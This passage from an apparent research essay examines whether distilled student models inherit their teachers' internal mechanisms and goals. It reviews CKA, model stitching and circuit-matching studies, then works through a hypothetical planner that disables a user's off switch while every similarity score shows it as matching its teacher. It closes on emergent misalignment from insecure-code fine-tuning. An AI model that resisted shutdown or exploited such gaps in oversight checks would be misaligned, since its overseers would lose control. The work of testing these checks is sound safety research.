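| SUB | Logits (squared) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic task, accuracy alone would not reveal that one student's representations were very different from the teacher's. On the bird images, the KL students were slightly better than their teachers at naming the class (93% against 91%), but a probe could read the attribute from them only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teachers and 3% for guessing. Changing the width of the students' embeddings between two and ten dimensions didn't help the KL students recover the attributes.

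On the synthetic task and SUB, the logit-matching students also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Part of the gap may therefore come from KL training minimising the divergence poorly, rather than from a difference between two equally close matches. This problem is reported only for those two datasets, so CIFAR-100 is probably the fairer comparison, and the gap there was smaller but still large. All of these networks are small, and none is a language model. A teacher's logits for very unlikely tokens may also be mostly noise, which a logit-matching student would have to copy.

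On SUB, the best students were those that matched absolute logit differences. Their mean canonical correlation with their teachers was 0.99, yet the probe was 17 percentage points less accurate on them than on the teachers.

All of this concerns the final layer. Nielsen and colleagues explain that extending their analysis to earlier layers would first require identifiability results for those layers, and that obtaining them is an open problem. This is a serious gap for an argument about reasoning, because the final layer holds the result of the network's computation just before it becomes a set of probabilities, and two networks could reach the same result in different ways. No theorem covers the earlier layers, so researchers have to measure their similarity directly.

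### What a high similarity score means

The usual tool for this is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations in one layer of each. Let A be the matrix of activations from the first network, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, and subtract each neuron's average from its row. Let B be the same for the second network. The linear version of CKA is

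CKA(A, B) = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of ABᵀ is proportional to the covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other. The numerator adds up the squares of these covariances, and the denominator scales the result so that a layer compared with itself scores 1. The two layers can have different numbers of neurons, which is convenient when the student is smaller than the teacher.

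CKA doesn't change if we rotate or reflect one network's activations, or multiply them all by the same number. This is sensible because two networks might store the same information along different axes, but it also means that two networks can get a perfect similarity score even when their activations differ.

Suppose the value along one axis in a layer is positive when a user has asked the system to stop and negative otherwise, and the next layer stops the system when the value is positive. If we copy the network and flip the sign of this axis without changing the next layer, the copy stops only when nobody has asked it to. Flipping the axis changes the sign of some covariances, but CKA squares them, so the score between the original layer and its copy is still exactly 1. The mean canonical correlation is also 1. If we also reversed the next layer's response to the axis, the copy would behave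 just like the original, and the score would again be 1. So a perfect score for one layer doesn't show how the rest of the network uses that layer.

The score can also stay high when information disappears. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated axes with equal variance, and we replace one of them with independent noise of the same variance. Ninety-nine axes still match, so the numerator is proportional to 99. Each term in the denominator is proportional to √100, so

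CKA = 99 / (√100 × √100) = 0.99

Removing everything that axis held lowers the CKA score by only one hundredth. If the axis had a tenth of the variance of each of the others, CKA would be about 0.9999. This insensitivity would matter a great deal if a goal could occupy just a few dimensions.

CKA can stay high despite much bigger losses when the axes have unequal variances. Suppose one axis has a variance of 100 and the other 99 have a variance of 1. If all 99 low-variance axes are replaced with noise, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99 again. The mean canonical correlation would fall to 0.01, because it weights all directions equally, regardless of variance. For the same reason, it stays at 0.99 when only one axis is lost, however important that axis is.

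### Tests on trained networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness using BERT, a language model. They deleted principal components, the main directions of variance, from its final layer, starting with the smallest. They measured how many they had to delete before the damaged layer looked less like the original than the final layer of a BERT trained from a different random start did.

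CKA did not detect the damage until 97% of the components had been removed. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A version of canonical correlation that gives more weight to important directions detected the damage after about 55% of the components had been removed, when accuracy had fallen to 75%. But it was too sensitive to the random start. It scored the seventh layers of two BERTs with different random starts as less alike than the seventh layer and *any* other layer of the same network. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, detected the damage at about 85%.

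Ding and colleagues also tested whether these scores could predict how networks behave on unusual inputs. They compared 100 BERT models that differed only in the random seed for their final stage of training. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and did about equally well on ordinary examples. On examples designed to catch models that rely on the two sentences sharing words, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Scores calculated only from ordinary examples partly predicted these differences, with rank correlations ranging from 0.46 for CKA to 0.57 for the weighted canonical correlation.

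That is quite impressive, since the scores never used the difficult examples. But when the models also differed in their earlier training, the rank correlations fell to between 0.20 and 0.24 on a test involving antonyms, and to at most 0.12 on one involving numbers. For image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, they were about 0.05. So two networks can look alike on ordinary inputs and still behave differently on unusual ones, and the scores don't reliably predict when this will happen. These models are old and small, but CKA is calculated the same way for larger ones.

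A low similarity score can also mislead. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to change CKA without changing what a network does. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they took two identical sets of representations and moved one data point in one set, which lowered CKA to almost zero but left the classes as easy to separate as before.

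CKA falls because a point that is far enough away accounts for nearly all the variance in its network, and the other network has no comparable outlier. With 1,000 inputs and 100 axes of equal variance, moving one typical point further and further away brings CKA down to about 0.01, even though the other 999 points haven't moved relative to one another. Davari and colleagues also altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores they had chosen in advance, while leaving its behaviour almost the same. They conclude that researchers should be cautious about relying on such scores.

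### Joining two networks together

CKA doesn't measure how later layers use a representation. Model stitching is meant to address this by including those layers in the test. Researchers connect the first part of one network (the sender) to the last part of another (the receiver), training only a simple linear layer between them. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, they count the two networks as compatible, and have often inferred that they hold similar information.

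Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this inference is unsafe. They used pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own background colour. A network can classify these pictures equally well by shape or by colour. To be sure which cue each network used, they trained one on digits with random background colours and another to name the colour while ignoring the digit. Stitching the colour network into the digit network worked at every point they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

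The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, even though it had learned not to use it. To rule this out, the researchers trained a sender on plain patches of colour, with no digits, and connected it to a receiver trained only on greyscale digits. They also trained and tested the connecting layer on plain colours, so there was no shape information to pass on. The receiver had been 99% accurate on digits. The combined network identified the colours with 100% accuracy, wherever the researchers joined the two.

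They then replaced the sender with ten clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and these also connected successfully to the digit network. Similar random clusters worked with a network trained on ImageNet. When they made the join after its second block of layers, the combined network was 97% accurate, and joins deeper in the network reached 100%. The ImageNet network itself was 76% accurate on photographs.

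In another test, Smith and colleagues joined a network to itself but changed the labels, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8, and so on. This also worked, especially in the later layers. They think this is because all these representations form well-separated clusters, and the connecting layer can map each cluster to any class, whatever it originally represented. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random clusters, making them overlap.

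The tests with plain colours and random clusters go beyond normal stitching, because the connecting layer learns a task that the receiver never did. But the first test with coloured digits used ordinary stitching, and it already failed to distinguish two networks that used different cues. This failure matters for distillation because a student that relies on a proxy for its teacher's reasons might pass a stitching test, then behave differently when the proxy no longer matches those reasons.

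Failure to connect two networks doesn't prove much either. Smith and colleagues couldn't connect a network trained on stylised pictures to the ordinary ImageNet network without a large loss of accuracy. This might mean that the representations were incompatible, but it might also mean that the stylised network was less capable or that training hadn't found a good connection.

### What the scores can still detect

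Representation scores detect large differences. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, CKA showed when adding layers to a plain network had become harmful, and showed no such problem in residual networks, where each block of layers adds to its input. When Ding and colleagues compared layers at different depths across several BERT models, CKA's rank correlation with differences in probe accuracy was 0.88 on one language task and 0.91 on another. A student whose middle layers have very little in common with its teacher's would probably stand out, and a developer would have good reason to investigate it. The outlier that Davari and colleagues used to manipulate CKA scores would also be easy to find in the activations.

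Two wide networks can have a high CKA score even if neither learned from the other, because CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as they become wider, starting with the early layers. To measure distillation's effect, a developer would have to compare the student's score with that of a similar network that was not trained on the teacher's outputs.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces the stitching failures that Smith and colleagues found to invariances, the changes to an input that a network ignores. A network that classifies by colour, for example, ignores changes of shape. The paper proposes a form of stitching that takes invariances into account, which ordinary stitching doesn't. In the reported tests, the revised method could distinguish networks that relied on different cues. It also made it much harder for the connecting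 layer to exploit cues that neither network had learned, though it didn't eliminate the problem. The researchers already knew about the cues they tested and had images in which to vary them, so their task was much easier than looking for an unknown difference between a teacher and a student.

Some theory also supports the scores. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error of a stitched network. If two representations are similar enough, one can replace the other with little loss on the task. But the stitched network has a new connecting layer, which can learn to flip a reversed axis back. The student has no such layer, so its later layers must use the representation as it is, and they may use it differently from the teacher's.

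## What matching circuits shows

A student may use a representation differently from its teacher, so the next step is to compare the two networks' circuits. In a language model, a circuit's components are usually attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the information at each token. Each layer has several heads and one MLP.

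Most of the detailed evidence on distillation comes from one small pair of models. The teacher is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The student, DistilGPT2, has 6 layers and 82 million parameters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distilled it from the teacher. Some of the teacher's circuits remain in the student, but at least one does not, and similarity scores were poor at detecting the loss.

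### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts with a task that has a right answer and a tempting wrong one. For example, a model might have to complete "After Mary and John got to the shop, John handed some milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, but the model might say "John". The usual measure of performance is the logit difference:

Δ = z(Mary) − z(John) = log [p(Mary) / p(John)]

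where z is a token's logit and p its probability. At Δ = 3 the model considers Mary about 20 times as likely as John. If Δ is negative, it prefers John.

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its activations with something uninformative, then measure how far Δ falls. In activation patching, they instead run the model on a corrupted prompt and insert one component's activations from a run on the correct prompt. If Δ rises, that component carries information needed for the task.

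Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, used both methods to study how GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 continue number sequences. Their prompts hide the numbers among other words ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2" and so on), and the model must supply the next number. They ablated each component by replacing its activations with their average on corrupted prompts, and kept it in the circuit if Δ fell by at least 20%. They then tested the connections between components in a similar way.

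Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered Δ by only 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. With nothing ablated, Δ was 6.12 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student. Ablating only the circuit brought these down to −0.28 and −0.31. These components therefore account for most of Δ on this task, although a different set might pass the same tests.

This is slow work even for small models. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs, which make about 12,000 pairs to consider. Haskins and Adams also studied the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which has over half a million pairs, but they did not try to extract its full circuit.

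### How the student continues a number sequence

After finding a circuit in each network, researchers have to decide which parts correspond. Haskins and Adams compared the heads by hand, based on which tokens each head attends to, and used activation patching to check the roles they assigned. They found three matching pairs and one teacher head with no counterpart. The table gives the fall in Δ when they ablated each head, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

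| Role | Teacher head | Student head | Fall in teacher | Fall in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33.18% | 87.73% |
| Moves them to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 41.64% | 72.83% |
| Finds the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 34.94% | 77.57% |
| Encodes the previous number | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 27.83% | – |

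The student relies much more on each head that it shares with the teacher. Ablating the number-detecting head lowers the logit difference by about 3.3 points in the student and only about 2.0 in the teacher, so the student's lower starting Δ doesn't fully explain its greater reliance. Patching suggests one reason. In the teacher, a second head in the same layer also carried information about the numbers, and Haskins and Adams think it is probably a backup. They found no backup in the student.

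The matching heads don't do exactly the same job either. The researchers checked which five tokens each head that finds the next number promotes most strongly. The correct number was among them in 87% of cases for the teacher and 97% for the student. But the teacher's head also promoted the last number in the prompt in 59% of cases, compared with only 4% for the student's. The student's head seems to be a more specialised version of the teacher's.

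Haskins and Adams compared the three main directions in which each MLP's activations vary. One MLP in the student resembled two consecutive MLPs in the teacher, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged the two. Another of the teacher's MLPs slightly hurt performance by favouring the last number in the prompt, and the student had nothing similar. Losing part of the teacher's circuit can therefore improve the student, but it still makes the student work differently from the teacher.

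Students also relied more heavily on single components than their teachers in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter student. Ablating a single component lowered Δ by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2, 6.3% in BERT and 16.9% in DistilBERT, and 0.8% in Llama and 2.2% in its student. The students' average drops were between 2.6 and 4 times as large as their teachers', more than the doubling we might expect from each student having half as many layers.

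Haskins and Adams suggest that this makes students more fragile on unusual inputs. That is plausible, but they only damaged the network and did not test it on such inputs. If they are right, a student could contain every important head in its teacher's circuit and still fail on inputs where the teacher would use another head as a backup.

Similar activations don't guarantee similar importance, either. In the BERT pair, the final MLPs of the teacher and student had a similarity of 0.928, but ablating the teacher's MLP lowered Δ by 77%, while ablating the student's lowered it by only 5%.

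### One circuit moved and another disappeared

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, studied the same GPT-2 pair on two other tasks. They first used CKA to compare representations in layers at about the same relative depth, so the student's last layer was paired with the teacher's last. The mean score was 0.921 overall, nearly 1 in the early layers and 0.790 in the late ones. When they paired layers by number, the score for the student's last layer fell to 0.314. The student therefore seems to go through roughly the same stages as the teacher in fewer layers.

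The first task used prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any number above 32. The teacher gave such numbers 85.5% of the probability, and the student gave them 75.0%. In the teacher, an attention head in layer 9 helps make the comparison. The student has only layers 0 to 5, but a head in its layer 4 attends to the prompt in almost the same way, with a mean correlation of 0.945 between the two attention patterns.

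The second task was to identify the indirect object, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The teacher chose the right name 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, which is worse than chance. The student's mean logit difference was −0.467, against 2.942 for the teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the student may favour names it has seen more often, since the wrong name appears twice in each prompt and the right one once, but they did not test this.

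To solve this task, GPT-2's early heads detect the repeated name, later heads suppress it, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. No student head performed this copying. Some had attention patterns fairly similar to the name movers', with correlations as high as 0.78, but none attended preferentially to the indirect object as the teacher's heads do. The largest contribution any layer made towards the right name was about 160 times smaller in the student than in the teacher.

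The mean CKA of 0.921 therefore didn't show that the student had lost this circuit. Part of the reason may be that Faumi and Sumanathilaka calculated CKA on short stories rather than on the prompts for this task. But a developer checking a student for an unknown problem wouldn't know which prompts to use.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its crucial steps fit within the student's depth. Their proposal is hard to judge from one surviving circuit and one lost one, especially as both depend on late layers in the teacher. They acknowledge that they tested only two circuits in one pair of models, and that they did not verify the whole chain of causes behind the student's year comparisons. The attention patterns alone can't verify that chain, because the failed name-mover matches also had similar patterns. Their result also doesn't rule out some other mechanism that partly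 solves the indirect-object task.

One of their tests also has a problem. They patched student heads that had the same layer and head numbers as the early heads in the teacher's circuit, and found little effect. But distillation can move a head to a different layer. For example, Haskins and Adams matched the teacher's head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, with head 11 in the student's layer 2, and their attention patterns were almost identical. So parts of the early circuit may survive in heads that the test did not patch, although the student still fails at the task as a whole.

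### Heads that the student may have inherited

The positions of these heads make it unclear how much distillation contributed to the matches. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say that DistilGPT2's developers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2. Its training procedure was similar to DistilBERT's, according to the model description on Microsoft's site. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021) report in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* that DistilBERT started with copies of its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11.

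If DistilGPT2 used the same layers, its layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9. Haskins and Adams found the three matching pairs for number sequences in these layers, and the heads in each pair have the same number. The student has 72 heads, so a match would fall in the predicted place by chance about once in 72 times. The head that attends to the previous token also fits the pattern, as does the head that helps to compare years, which is the same one that finds the next number in a sequence.

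The teacher head with no counterpart in the student was in layer 1, and the unhelpful MLP was in layer 8. The developers copied neither layer. Some of what looks like the student selecting or discarding parts of its teacher may therefore reflect which layers they copied before training began.

The role of copying is inferred from the positions of the heads, and neither study tested it. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because some name movers are in layer 9, which would have been copied, yet their function disappeared. In the BERT pair, the matching heads were not where copying would have put them.

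Even so, the safety argument holds only if training a student to match its teacher's outputs also makes its internals match, and a head copied from the teacher is poor evidence of that. A good control would be a model that starts with the same copied layers but trains without a teacher. Li and colleagues built several six-layer models of this kind. One predicted text about as well as DistilGPT2 after 49 hours of training, while DistilGPT2 took 768. If that model's circuits resembled GPT-2's as closely as DistilGPT2's do, we would have little reason to credit distillation for the resemblance.

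### A high score for a student that prefers the wrong answer

Comparing circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams also proposed a single alignment score. The first step is to measure each component's influence on a task. Let D(c) be the amount by which Δ falls when we ablate component c, with any rise counted as zero. Its influence is

I(c) = D(c) / (largest D in the same model)

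so the most important component in each model has an influence of 1. The next step is to pair each teacher component t with the student component s of the same type that is most similar to it. Several teacher components can share one student component. For heads, the similarity S(t, s) is the cosine between their average activations over the task's prompts. For MLPs, it is the average absolute cosine between the three main directions of variation. The alignment score is then

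A = (1/n) Σ S(t, s) × (1 − |I(t) − I(s)|)

where the sum runs over all n teacher components. A pair scores well if its activations are similar and it is about equally important, relative to the rest of the network, in both models.

The table shows the scores Haskins and Adams report. The logit differences in the last two columns are calculated from the average and gap they give for each pair. Some differ slightly from the figures above because they come from larger samples.

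| Models | Task | Alignment | Teacher's Δ | Student's Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama pair | Factual questions | 0.981 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Llama pair | Number sequences | 0.978 | 4.18 | 4.87 |
| GPT-2 pair | Number sequences | 0.945 | 6.12 | 3.92 |
| GPT-2 pair | Sequences in words | 0.940 | 3.85 | −1.68 |
| GPT-2 pair | Indirect object | 0.918 | 3.16 | −0.54 |
| BERT pair | Number sequences | 0.887 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
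| BERT pair | Indirect object | 0.880 | 3.15 | 1.35 |
| BERT pair | Sequences in words | 0.841 | −0.08 | −0.73 |

On the indirect-object task, the GPT-2 pair scores 0.918 even though the teacher typically gives the right name about 24 times the probability of the wrong one, and the student gives the *wrong* name about 1.7 times the probability of the right one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found the same reversal with their own prompts. When the sequences use words such as "four, five, six", the GPT-2 pair scores 0.940, but the student also gives the wrong word more than five times the probability of the right one.

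The formula allows this for several reasons, the simplest being that it uses only changes in Δ, never Δ itself. Suppose a student has a Δ of 3.5, and we subtract 4 from its Δ in every run, with and without ablation. The student now prefers the wrong name, but every D(c) and the alignment score stay the same.

Scaling the influences also hides differences in size. If the most important head in the teacher adds 2 to Δ and its counterpart in the student adds only 0.02, both have an influence of 1. And because the formula counts a rise in Δ as zero, a student component that pushes towards the wrong name has the same influence as one that does nothing.

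The average also includes a great many components that have little to do with the task. Suppose that 150 of GPT-2's 156 components have no influence and a similarity of 0.95 with their student counterparts. The other six do all the work in the teacher, with an influence of 1 each, and their counterparts do nothing. Those six pairs contribute zero, and the alignment score is

A = (150 × 0.95) / 156 ≈ 0.913

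This is close to the real score of 0.918, although the student in this example has lost the whole circuit and the real student has probably lost less. Haskins and Adams found a loose match for a name mover in its last layer, with much less attention on the right name, and a weakened version of another head in the circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no working name mover. The two teams searched differently, but both found that the student can't finish the task.

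Comparing average activations is a further weakness. A head that moves names has to produce different activations for "Mary" and "John", and averaging over many prompts removes most of that difference. The average then reflects features the prompts share, such as their grammar.

The score detects some differences between models. It fell when Haskins and Adams added noise to the student's activations, and it was only 0.765 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student. The Llama pair scored higher than the GPT-2 pair, and the GPT-2 pair higher than the BERT pair, under every variation of the formula they tried. The exact scores were less stable, and on number sequences the GPT-2 pair's score ranged from 0.812 to 0.948 depending on the method of scaling and pairing.

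Haskins and Adams recommend the score mainly for choosing between students that perform about equally well. That seems reasonable, since an ordinary accuracy test would already have caught the reversals in the table. But the safety argument works only if internal similarity is evidence about behaviour that nobody has tested, and this score can be above 0.9 even when the student prefers the wrong answer on the prompts used to calculate it.

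### Training the student to match

Students might resemble their teachers more if they were trained to. Wu, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024), comparing the models' behaviour rather than their circuits. They counted two models as sharing a mechanism if both respond in the same way when a particular feature of the input changes. For instance, if changing the background of a picture alters one model's answer but not the other's, only the first relies on the background.

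In one experiment, the teacher learned a difficult rule about strings of bits. The distillation data also contained a much simpler cue that gave the same answer. If some of the examples lacked the cue, the student eventually learned the difficult rule, though more slowly. If every example contained the cue, the student could match the teacher's answers with the cue alone, and it never learned the rule.

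Wu and colleagues tried two stronger forms of distillation. One also matched how the outputs change when the input changes slightly, which helped the student learn the difficult rule faster when some examples lacked the cue. The other trained the student's representations just before the output to share information with the teacher's. In tests on images, this second method brought the student's outputs closest to the teacher's and reduced the student's reliance on some simple cues, but accuracy was about 40% lower after the same amount of training. Neither method transferred the teacher's mechanisms completely. Wu and colleagues suggested that later work might look for the circuits involved.

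Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, trained students with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to match particular circuits in a Llama 3 teacher with 8 billion. One task was to track where objects are, such as which box contains the keys. The other was to work out what a character in a story believes. For example, if Tom moves Sarah's book from the drawer while she is out of the room, the model should say that Sarah still expects to find it in the drawer.

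They first identified the heads that matter for each task in both models. They then paired each student head with the teacher head whose ablation left performance at the most similar level. The loss was

L = L(task) + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

where L(task) trains the student on the teacher's answers, the sum runs over the paired heads, and λ sets how much the match counts. Training changed only 11–15% of the student's heads. The table gives accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter student.

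| Training | Tracking objects | Characters' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus CKA between whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus CKA between paired heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| The same, plus CKA between random pairs | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 0.85 | 0.76 |

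Matching the paired heads closed more than three-quarters of the gap to the teacher in tracking objects, but well under half of it in understanding beliefs. Matching randomly paired heads made the student worse than it was before training, so the choice of pairs matters. The pairing rule is still crude, because two heads can be equally important while doing completely different jobs.

The resulting similarity is not independent evidence that the student works like its teacher, because training rewarded a high CKA. The score can also be high even when small but important differences remain. Wadhwa and colleagues recognised that better accuracy didn't establish that the two models work alike either, and ran further tests on the smaller student with new object-tracking prompts.

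CKA between the paired heads rose from 0.37 before training to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. The match therefore extends to new prompts of the same kind, but training directly rewarded higher CKA. The other two tests are more informative because their measures were not part of the loss. The student's heads put 56% of their attention on the correct object, up from 37% before training and compared with 44% after training on answers alone. The researchers also patched each head and ranked the heads by their effect on the answer. The rank correlation between student heads and their teacher counterparts rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone.

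This is decent evidence that some of the teacher's mechanism transferred to the student. But a correlation of 0.55 still leaves large differences, and all the tests used the task the student had trained on. Haskins and Adams suggest adding their alignment score to the training loss. A developer who did that would then need other tests, preferably ones that intervene on the network in ways the loss did not cover.

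Circuit distillation also has requirements that would be very hard to meet for a goal. Researchers must already know the relevant circuit in the teacher, and the student must have a weak version of the ability so that researchers can pair its heads with the teacher's. Wadhwa and colleagues chose their two tasks because earlier work had described the circuits.

Every circuit in these studies serves a narrow task: continuing a sequence, comparing two years, choosing a name, finding an object or working out what a character believes. A system with the goal of helping its user and one with the goal of deceiving them would both benefit from tracking objects and beliefs, and they could use identical circuits to do it. Even a perfect match on all of these tasks would not show what goals the student uses those abilities for.

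## What would count as a goal inside a network

To find out what goals a network's circuits serve, we need some idea of what a goal in a network would be. Philosophers and AI researchers have at least three accounts, and each sets a different requirement for the argument from similarity.

### Goals as patterns of choice

On a dispositional account, a goal is a pattern in what a system would choose across many situations. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.) uses a definition of this kind, under which a language model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from its training. The model may have other objectives, even conflicting ones, and it doesn't need an internal representation of any of them.

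On this account, we could learn a student's goals without looking inside it if we could watch it in every possible situation. Since we can't, internal similarity may still be useful as evidence about choices nobody has tested. Its value depends on how well it predicts those choices. The similarity scores that Ding and colleagues tested predicted behaviour on unusual inputs moderately well in one test and hardly at all in others.

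A purely behavioural standard can also be too broad. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether artificial systems can have beliefs and desires, notes that under some versions even a thermometer might have them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers this objection by requiring that the attribution explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

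Even when a goal explains behaviour well, the same behaviour may fit several goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another test, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time.

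The model may slightly value keys, or it may mistakenly expect to need one, and its choices on these grids could be the same either way. Its failures are also ambiguous. It made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but it may have been just as strongly directed at the goal there and less able to find the way.

### Goals as internal variables

On a representational account, a goal is an internal variable that stands for an outcome and helps select actions that bring that outcome about.

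*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two standards that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. Under the information standard, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present. Under the use standard, a state represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats, so amplifying it might make the system talk about them or seek them out. Many philosophers think neither standard is enough on its own, and theories increasingly combine them.

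But a goal also involves an attitude toward what is represented. A system that believes a war has started and one that wants to start a war both represent the war. Chalmers points out that even if we find the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system, it could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Linear probes don't obviously solve this. To train a probe for a belief about a board game, researchers can compare the network's activations with the actual board. To train one for a goal, they would need an independent way of knowing the network's goal, which is what they are trying to find out.

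On this account, the student shares its teacher's goal only if it represents the relevant outcome and uses that representation to choose actions that promote or prevent the outcome, as the teacher does. A high CKA score or a successful probe is mainly evidence about what the student represents. Researchers need interventions to test whether the student uses that representation to choose its actions.

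### Goals as objectives of a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a narrower account. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

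A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did. Even when a network does search, its objective can differ from the one we would infer from its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might be searching for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might competently go to the wrong place.

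For a student to share its teacher's goal in this sense, it must carry out a search and use the same objective. Distillation may remove the search. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, learns to predict the result of a tree search. A student like that could make all the same choices as its teacher but have no mesa-objective to compare with the teacher's. Lacking a mesa-objective wouldn't necessarily make it safe. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but they acknowledge that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

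### Two planners that differ by a sign

Suppose two planners consider the same plans, predict the same outcomes, and choose the plan with the highest value. T is how well a plan does the user's task. K is 1 if the user can still switch the system off afterwards, and 0 otherwise. The planners value outcomes as follows:

V₁ = T + 3K

V₂ = T − 3K

The first planner wants the user to stay in control, and the second wants the opposite.

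In training, every available plan leaves the user in control, so K is always 1. This adds 3 to every plan's value for the first planner and subtracts 3 for the second, so neither planner's ranking of plans changes. If each planner turns its values into probabilities with a softmax, the probabilities are also identical, because a softmax ignores a constant added to every score. Distilling the first planner into the second would produce no loss, so training would not correct the sign.

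Suppose both planners can choose between plan A, with T = 10 and K = 1, and plan B, with T = 10 and K = 0. The first planner values A at 13 and B at 10, so it picks A. The second values A at 7 and B at 10, so it picks B, which disables the off switch.

This is how the measures from earlier sections would compare them:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the training cases | 0 |
| CKA and mean canonical correlation in the shared world model | 1 |
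| Accuracy of a linear probe for K | The same in both |
| CKA between V₁ and V₂, if one plan in 100 removes the user's control | About 0.996 |
| Haskins and Adams's alignment score, with 156 components | At least 0.987 |
| Number of weights that differ | 1 |

The figure of 0.996 assumes that T has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to K. The variance of T is then 100 and that of 3K is about 0.09, so V₁ and V₂ have a correlation of 0.998. CKA between two single numbers is the square of their correlation. If one attention head writes the term with the reversed sign and the other 155 components match perfectly, the alignment score is at least (155 − 1)/156, because the reversed head can lower the total by at most 2. If an MLP wrote the term instead, the score would still be 1, because it ignores the sign of an MLP's activations.

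An interchange intervention could distinguish the planners. If researchers take K = 1 from one plan and insert it into the evaluation of a plan with K = 0, V₁ rises by 3 and V₂ falls by 3. To find this difference, they would have to suspect that K matters and check the direction of its effect. If they recorded only that K affects each planner's choices, they could not tell the planners apart.

A real network may not store its values so neatly. If concern for the user's control involved thousands of components, reversing it would probably change more of the network's internals. The example proves only that none of these scores can guarantee shared goals. Only experiments on trained networks can show how much a small internal difference can change what a model does.

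### Small changes with broad effects

Some of the best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that a language model can learn from narrow harmful training data. For example, researchers might train a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without ever disclosing the security flaws. The model may then give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

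Researchers often produce this effect with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to some of its weight matrices. At rank 1, the new matrix is

W′ = W + c·baᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers and c is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The addition responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes along one direction in its output.

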